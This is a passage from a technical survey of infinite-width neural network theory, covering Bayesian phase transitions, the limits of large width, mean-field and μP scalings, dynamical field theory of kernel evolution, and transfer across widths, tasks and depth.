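Below 218 examples, the only peak is at c = 0. At 218 a second peak appears, and at about 300 it becomes the higher one, with c = 0.92. The most probable overlap therefore jumps from 0 to 0.92, which physicists call a first-order phase transition. For a linear target and a linear unit, c² replaces c⁶ and the most probable overlap changes continuously. It is zero up to 97 examples and then follows c² = 1 − 97/m.

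These numbers are rough because averages hide the chance patterns in a small dataset. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2024) solve a much fuller model with many hidden units for a cubic target and modular addition. They also find a first-order transition, which they connect to grokking.

The calculation also shows that increasing the width suppresses the transition. In a network of n units, each output weight has prior variance 1/n, and averaging over that weight multiplies the gain in fit by m/(m + n). If we ignore all the other units, the transition moves from 300 examples to about 380 at a width of 100, 1,900 at 10,000 and 17,500 at one million. For a fixed dataset, the transition therefore disappears as the number of units grows.

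### The case against width

If wide layers suppress adaptation, widening a network could make it perform worse. This is hard to test, because a wider network can also represent more functions. Aitchison's argument for finite networks relied on a small solvable example. Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, found a way to separate the loss of adaptation from the gain in capacity.

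In a deep Gaussian process, each layer is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process. With suitable kernels, the model can represent essentially any continuous function even if its hidden layer has only one unit, so extra width adds no capacity. Yet it provably converges to an ordinary single-layer Gaussian process as its layers widen. In one illustration, a model of width 1 fits a sudden step in the data by stretching the inputs near the step. As the width grows, the model loses this ability and smooths the step out.

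Pleiss and Cunningham tested deep Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks at widths from 1 to 256 on six regression datasets with at most 1,000 training points, using Monte Carlo sampling from the posterior. The deep Gaussian processes usually predicted best at width 1 or 2 and got worse as width increased. The Bayesian neural networks did best with about 8 to 16 hidden units, presumably because narrower ones lacked capacity. They set the hyperparameters using the infinite-width model's marginal likelihood, which favoured that model, so the narrow models' advantage is convincing for data of this size.

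Depth had the opposite effect, as going from one layer to three with means and covariances held equal improved predictions on five of the six datasets. Pleiss and Cunningham prove that depth makes the prior less Gaussian, with a sharper peak and heavier tails, while width makes it more Gaussian.

### From the posterior to gradient descent

Gradient descent produces samples from the Bayesian posterior over the weights if its weight decay matches the prior, every step adds a small amount of suitably scaled Gaussian noise, and it runs for long enough with small enough steps. Ordinary training lacks the right noise and runs for a limited time, and its weight decay, if any, rarely matches a prior that anyone would choose.

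Some conclusions about finite networks hold qualitatively for both the posterior and gradient descent, but the size of the effect differs. In the example with orthogonal inputs and half as many training examples as hidden units, both change the hidden layer's similarities only along the label vector. The posterior raises them in that direction by 50%, and gradient descent by 22%.

Phase transitions carry over least well, because training may never reach the better peak. In the cubic example with 300 examples, the posterior density at the lowest point between the two peaks is several million times smaller than at c = 0. Noisy gradient descent would have to cross this low-density region by chance, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the input dimension if the number of examples per dimension stays fixed. A random unit typically starts with an overlap of about 0.1, where the data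 pull harder than the prior only above about 330,000 examples. That number is of order d³, as is the number a fixed kernel needs. Between 300 and 330,000 examples, the posterior contains the feature, but a typical unit initially drifts away from it.

Pleiss and Cunningham also tested ordinary training, with Adam and a penalty on the squared weights. On MNIST, networks with a fairly strong penalty were most accurate at a width of about 1,000. On CIFAR-10, residual networks with 8 and 14 layers, trained without data augmentation, did best with between 500 and 1,000 units. But weaker penalties tended to give higher accuracy on MNIST, and with a very weak penalty, wider networks did as well or better. Extra width thus hurt accuracy where the penalty made training most like Bayesian inference.

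## Infinite-width limits in which features do change

In most of the comparisons so far, wider networks changed their features less because of how their outputs were scaled, not because they had more units. Those networks multiply the output sum by 1/√n, or start the output weights at that size, which lets them fit the labels while the hidden units hardly change. With a factor of 1/n and a higher learning rate, the features change by the same amount at any width.

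### Replacing 1/√n by 1/n

Take the earlier network with one hidden layer and one input coordinate, but divide the sum by n:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢx).

Every aᵢ and wᵢ is again standard normal. Before training, the output is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and its variance is E[φ(wx)²]/n. An infinitely wide network therefore starts with an output of zero instead of a random draw from a Gaussian process.

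The slope of the output with respect to wᵢ is aᵢφ'(wᵢx)x/n. With a learning rate that doesn't depend on width, each hidden weight would move by about 1/n, and the output would also change by only 1/n. The learning rate therefore has to grow in proportion to n. If it is ηn, one step on an example (x, y) changes the weight wᵢ by

η (y − f(x)) aᵢ φ'(wᵢx) x.

The factors of the width n cancel, so each hidden weight moves by order one. Each movement changes the output by about 1/n, and the n changes add up to order one.

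The linear example with x = 1 and label y shows the difference. If we absorb the factor n from the learning rate into the kernel Θ, the equations become

df/dt = Θ(y − f) and dΘ/dt = 4f(y − f).

The second equation no longer contains 1/n, and the kernel's final value is 2√(1 + y²) at any width. The table compares the two scalings for y = 1, ignoring small random differences in the starting weights.

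| Width | Kernel growth with 1/√n | Typical movement of a hidden weight with 1/√n | Kernel growth with 1/n | Typical movement of a hidden weight with 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 41% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.005 | 41% | 0.47 |

### From one hidden layer to deep networks

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen studied this scaling in 2018, as did Chizat and Bach. It is called the mean-field limit, a term from physics for systems in which each particle responds to the others only through an average. Here the average is the network's output f. All the units receive the same error y − f, so theorists can replace the list of n units with a probability distribution over pairs (a, w) and write a differential equation for how that distribution changes.

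In a deep network, signals die out on the way through if every layer averages its inputs with a factor of 1/n. To avoid this, Geiger and colleagues (2020) rescaled only the output and kept the usual random weights in the hidden layers. In small experiments, networks of different widths then had similar losses and changed their features by similar amounts.

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) works out the right scaling for every layer. If the output weights start at size 1/n instead of 1/√n, the gradient that reaches a hidden unit is about 1/n. A unit in a later hidden layer has n incoming weights whose changes add up, so a learning rate of order one changes its summed input by order one. A unit in the first hidden layer has a fixed number of inputs, so its weights need a learning rate proportional to n. The n output weights have gradients of order one,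 so their learning rate must fall like 1/n.

The result is the maximal update parameterization, μP. The table compares how three parameterizations scale with width: μP, the NTK parameterization, and the standard parameterization at its highest stable learning rate for the squared loss. The weights in the table include any multiplying factors from the network's formula, so that the three are comparable.

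| Weights | Standard: initial size | Standard: learning rate | NTK: initial size | NTK: learning rate | μP: initial size | μP: learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1 | 1/n | 1 | 1 | 1 | n |
| Later hidden layers | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/√n | 1 |
| Output layer | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |

With one hidden layer, μP is the same as the mean-field scaling. The hidden layers of a deep μP network start with the usual random weights, so the NNGP recursion still gives the similarity between any two inputs at each hidden layer before training. "Maximal" means that each layer learns as fast as possible without the activations or outputs growing with width. Yang and Hu prove that μP is the only stable scaling of this kind in which every layer learns this fast.

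### Kernel behaviour or feature learning

Yang and Hu also classified every scaling in which the layers' factors, their initial variances and the learning rate are powers of n. They excluded scalings in which activations or outputs diverge, and those in which training never changes the output. Under the remaining scalings, after a fixed number of SGD steps, the infinite-width network either changes the activations of its last hidden layer by order one or follows the fixed-kernel equation, but not both.

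Yang and Hu prove that a network's activations change in the limit exactly when the table of similarities between inputs does. This needed proof because the activations could in principle rotate while all the similarities stayed the same, and then a new output layer would gain nothing from the training. Their result also rules out a limit that follows the kernel equation plus a few higher-order terms.

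In the proof, the last hidden layer changes by an amount of order n^(−r). Stability requires r ≥ 0. Features change when r = 0, and any larger r gives a kernel limit. For both the standard and NTK parameterizations, r = 1/2.

The theorem assumes tanh or a smooth approximation to ReLU, and it fails for linear networks. If we fix the output weights of the linear example and train only the hidden ones, the features change by order one but the kernel stays constant. The theorem also doesn't cover catapults, because they take about log n steps. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, for which a nonlinear version of the kernel equation replaces the ordinary one.

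In a kernel limit, pretraining is useless if people then replace the output layer, as they often do for a new task. Yang and Hu prove this even for fine-tuning that updates all the layers. They compared the limits on Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word from text, and on learning to recognise handwritten characters from a handful of examples. On both tasks, the infinitely wide μP network outperformed the kernels and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they widened. The calculation was feasible because the networks were linear. An infinitely wide linear μP network with d inputs and k outputs trains exactly like one with d + k hidden units and particular nonrandom initial weights.

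In every feature-learning limit, the initial output is zero and the trained network does not depend on the random draw of its initial weights, so there is no longer a Gaussian process over outputs. Averaging networks trained from different random initial weights therefore has no benefit at infinite width, although it helped the finite networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison.

The earlier proof that Bayesian inference can't change the features also no longer applies. With a factor of 1/n, only an exponentially small fraction of random networks have outputs as large as the labels, so conditioning on noise-free labels can change the hidden layer a lot. In the Bayesian linear network from the previous section, the equation for the scale A becomes A² − A − mR = 0 at infinite width. For a single example with R = 1, A is 1.62 instead of 1.

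### The richness parameter

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, add one number, γ₀, that controls how much the features change. With one hidden layer, the network is

f(x) = (1/(γ₀n)) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢx),

and the learning rate is proportional to γ₀²n. Theorists call γ₀ the richness, because "rich" is their term for the opposite of lazy. A small γ₀ makes training lazy by magnifying the output, as Chizat and colleagues' factor α did.

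In the linear example, training multiplies the kernel by √(1 + γ₀²y²). For y = 1, the kernel grows by 0.5% at γ₀ = 0.1, by 41% at γ₀ = 1, and to about ten times its initial size at γ₀ = 10. As γ₀ goes to zero, the network becomes an NTK model.

A network of width n in the NTK parameterization has γ₀ = 1/√n, so widening it also makes it lazier. When Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran widened their convolutional network and its error rose towards the kernel's, they were also reducing its richness, so the earlier experiments don't separate the two effects.

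Bordelon and Pehlevan separated the effects of width and γ₀ by training convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. At equal γ₀, the loss and the similarities between images in the last hidden layer followed nearly the same course at both widths. Raising γ₀ made the networks train faster and their similarities line up with the labels sooner.

### Kernels that change during training

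When γ₀ is above zero, Θ changes during training, and the theory has to predict that change without training a network.

With one hidden layer of infinite width, the units are independent and differ only in their random starting values. It is enough to follow a typical unit with output weight a and hidden sum z(x). For inputs with d coordinates and examples (xⱼ, yⱼ), the equations are

da/dt = γ₀ Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) φ(z(xⱼ)),

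dz(x)/dt = γ₀ Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) a φ'(z(xⱼ)) x·xⱼ/d,

f(x) = (1/γ₀) E[a φ(z(x))],

where E is the average over units. At the start, z is a Gaussian process with kernel x·x'/d. Training adds terms that depend on the labels and on the unit's own output weight, so the trained z is generally not Gaussian. We can solve the equations by simulating many such units together and averaging over them at each step.

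In deeper networks, activations and gradients also depend on their values earlier in training. Each hidden weight matrix W carries activations forward, and its transpose carries gradients back. After one training step, the activations depend on the transpose, so multiplying them by W again adds a non-Gaussian term. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore track how similar a layer's activations are for every pair of inputs at every pair of times, and do the same for its gradients.

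These tables determine how the units behave but are themselves computed from averages over the units, so the method starts from a guess. It samples units using the guessed tables, computes new tables from their averages, and repeats until the tables stop changing. The final tables give the NTK at every moment and all the outputs. Physicists first developed this kind of method, called dynamical mean-field theory, for disordered magnets. Bordelon and Pehlevan's derivation is partly heuristic, but at γ₀ = 1 it gives the equations that Yang and Hu had derived rigorously with Tensor Programs.

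Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the theory on a tanh network with three hidden layers, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. It predicted the loss curves, the distribution of the hidden sums and the final similarity tables, and the agreement was nearly perfect at widths of about 500 or more. For a five-layer linear network with γ₀ = 1, the fixed kernel and its first-order correction both failed, while the full theory remained accurate.

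The calculation becomes very large for realistic datasets. The table shows how it grows with the number of training examples, m, and training steps, T, leaving out constants.

| Method | Memory | Time to get the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training a network of width n | n² | mn²T |
| Fixed NTK | m² | m³ |
| Self-consistent kernels | m²T² | m³T³ |

Computing the self-consistent kernels for 50,000 images and 1,000 steps takes on the order of 10²³ operations, while training a network of width 1,000 takes about 5 × 10¹³. It is therefore usually easier to approximate the infinite-width limit by training a very wide network.

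### Agreement across widths

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained practical architectures of increasing width in μP and checked whether their behaviour stopped changing. They used the widest network as a proxy for the infinite one. In the main experiments, each network saw fresh data throughout or almost throughout training.

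| Task | Network | Width at which loss curves nearly agree |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, one pass | residual network | 128 |
| ImageNet, four passes with heavy augmentation | residual network | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (encyclopedia text), one pass | transformer | about 4,000 |

Practitioners use networks of these widths, and GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. Besides the loss, wide networks had nearly the same outputs on individual test examples, similarities between pairs of inputs, and attention patterns. In the CIFAR-5m networks, the distribution of hidden sums was Gaussian before training and clearly non-Gaussian afterwards, but it hardly depended on width. The sharpness also rose to about the same level at each width.

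On the harder tasks, narrower networks kept up early in training and then fell behind, so the width needed to match the limit grew with training time. Averaging several networks removed the part of the gap caused by random initial weights, but a single wide network still beat an ensemble of narrow ones. Wider networks did better as long as the data were fresh, whereas Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran had found that an intermediate width worked best. This suggests that the decline they saw at large widths came from richness falling as width grew, rather than from width itself.

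The agreement was weaker when networks were trained for many passes over the same data. The training loss kept changing with width, even for the widest networks, although the test loss converged.

### Using one learning rate at many widths

The best-known practical use of μP is to tune a small model and reuse its settings in a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues showed in 2022 that the best hyperparameters under μP stay nearly the same as a network widens. For example, someone who tunes a network of width 256 with SGD and then trains one of width 4,096 would multiply the first layer's learning rate by 16, divide the output layer's by 16, and keep the other layers' learning rates the same. The factors are different for Adam.

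The NTK parameterization also has a stable infinite-width limit, but its best learning rates still shift with width, so a stable limit isn't enough to keep them fixed. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) explain how μP differs using the largest eigenvalue λ of the NTK, which sets the highest stable learning rate, about 2/λ. They calculated how λ grows during training in deep linear networks whose width, input dimension and number of examples are comparable. The growth depended strongly on width in the NTK parameterization but hardly at all under μP.

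The one-example linear network behaves the same way. With a label of 10, its kernel in the NTK parameterization ends near 6.6 at width 10 and near 2.1 at width 1,000, so the highest stable learning rate at the end of training rises from 0.30 to 0.95. Under μP the kernel ends near 20.1 at both widths.

### Transfer to a second task

The online dispute over feature learning was largely about transfer, and these limits let us calculate when transfer works. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan solve the case of a linear network with one hidden layer in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025). They first train the network on a linear function of d random coordinates, with unlimited data and richness γ. This adds a term of strength χ = √(1 + γ²) − 1 to the network's kernel along the learned direction. They then freeze the hidden layer and fit a new output layer to νd examples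 of a second linear function, with ν below 1.

If both tasks have the same target, the test error on the second is

(1 − ν)/(1 + χν)²,

on a scale where always guessing zero scores 1. With half as many examples as coordinates, the error is 0.50 without pretraining, 0.34 after pretraining with γ = 1, and 0.016 with γ = 10. A fixed kernel would stay at 0.50. If the targets are only partly aligned, pretraining on unlimited data helps less but never hurts.

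Pretraining can hurt when the first task has limited data, because the kernel then also strengthens directions that reflect chance patterns in the sample. Extreme richness can also collapse the kernel to the learned direction alone. In that case, if the correlation between the two targets is 0.5, the error can't fall below 0.75 however much data the second task has.

Lauditi and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks of width 20,000, and the theory matched the networks' learning curves. Pretraining on 10,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes lowered the error on two other classes with only 200 training images. Pretraining on a linear function helped a network learn its square, but pretraining on a degree-5 polynomial didn't help it learn a degree-2 one, even though the two depended on similar directions.

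### Infinite depth

Depth can also go to infinity without stopping feature learning. In a residual network with L layers, a scaling called depth-μP multiplies each layer's contribution by 1/√L. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, prove that the limit is simpler at infinite depth than at finite depth. The extra term from using each weight matrix both forward and backward remains at infinite width, but its total effect over all layers shrinks like 1/L. The forward and backward weights can therefore be treated as independent, while the features still change.

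Yao and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by giving the backward pass an independent copy of the initial weights. In depth-μP networks of width 128, the losses stayed close to those of ordinary training, even at moderate depths. Without the depth scaling, the two sets of losses diverged. The proof covers residual networks with a single weight matrix per block, trained on one example at a time for a fixed number of steps. It takes the width to infinity before the depth.

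### Large datasets and many outputs

Most of these theories hold the number of examples and training steps fixed while the width grows. An infinitely wide network never runs out of capacity, so these theories can't predict how a real model's performance levels off when it has too few units for its data. Lauditi and colleagues (2026) call the infinite-width description "overly optimistic" when the total data is large compared with the model. This is usually the case for large language models.

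Lauditi and colleagues also measured the singular values of weight matrices, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The singular values of a random matrix fill a predictable range, and the theory predicts that training pushes a few of them out of it while the rest stay put. This happened in residual networks on CIFAR-10, in almost the same way at widths from 256 to 2,048. The prediction did not hold on ImageNet or in GPT-style language models, where training changed the singular values throughout that range.

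A likely reason is that the theory assumes the number of outputs stays fixed as the width grows, while one of the language models had a vocabulary of about 50,000 and a width of 768. Lauditi and colleagues solved a linear model in which the number of outputs grows with the width, but only for a single step of gradient descent.

Closed formulas are also rare. The ones in this section come from linear networks and very simple data, and even there Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan had to leave three coefficients unsolved when the first task had limited data. For nonlinear networks, theorists have to solve the equations numerically for each dataset. The NTK formula needs only one matrix inversion, which is one reason people still use it for networks it describes poorly.
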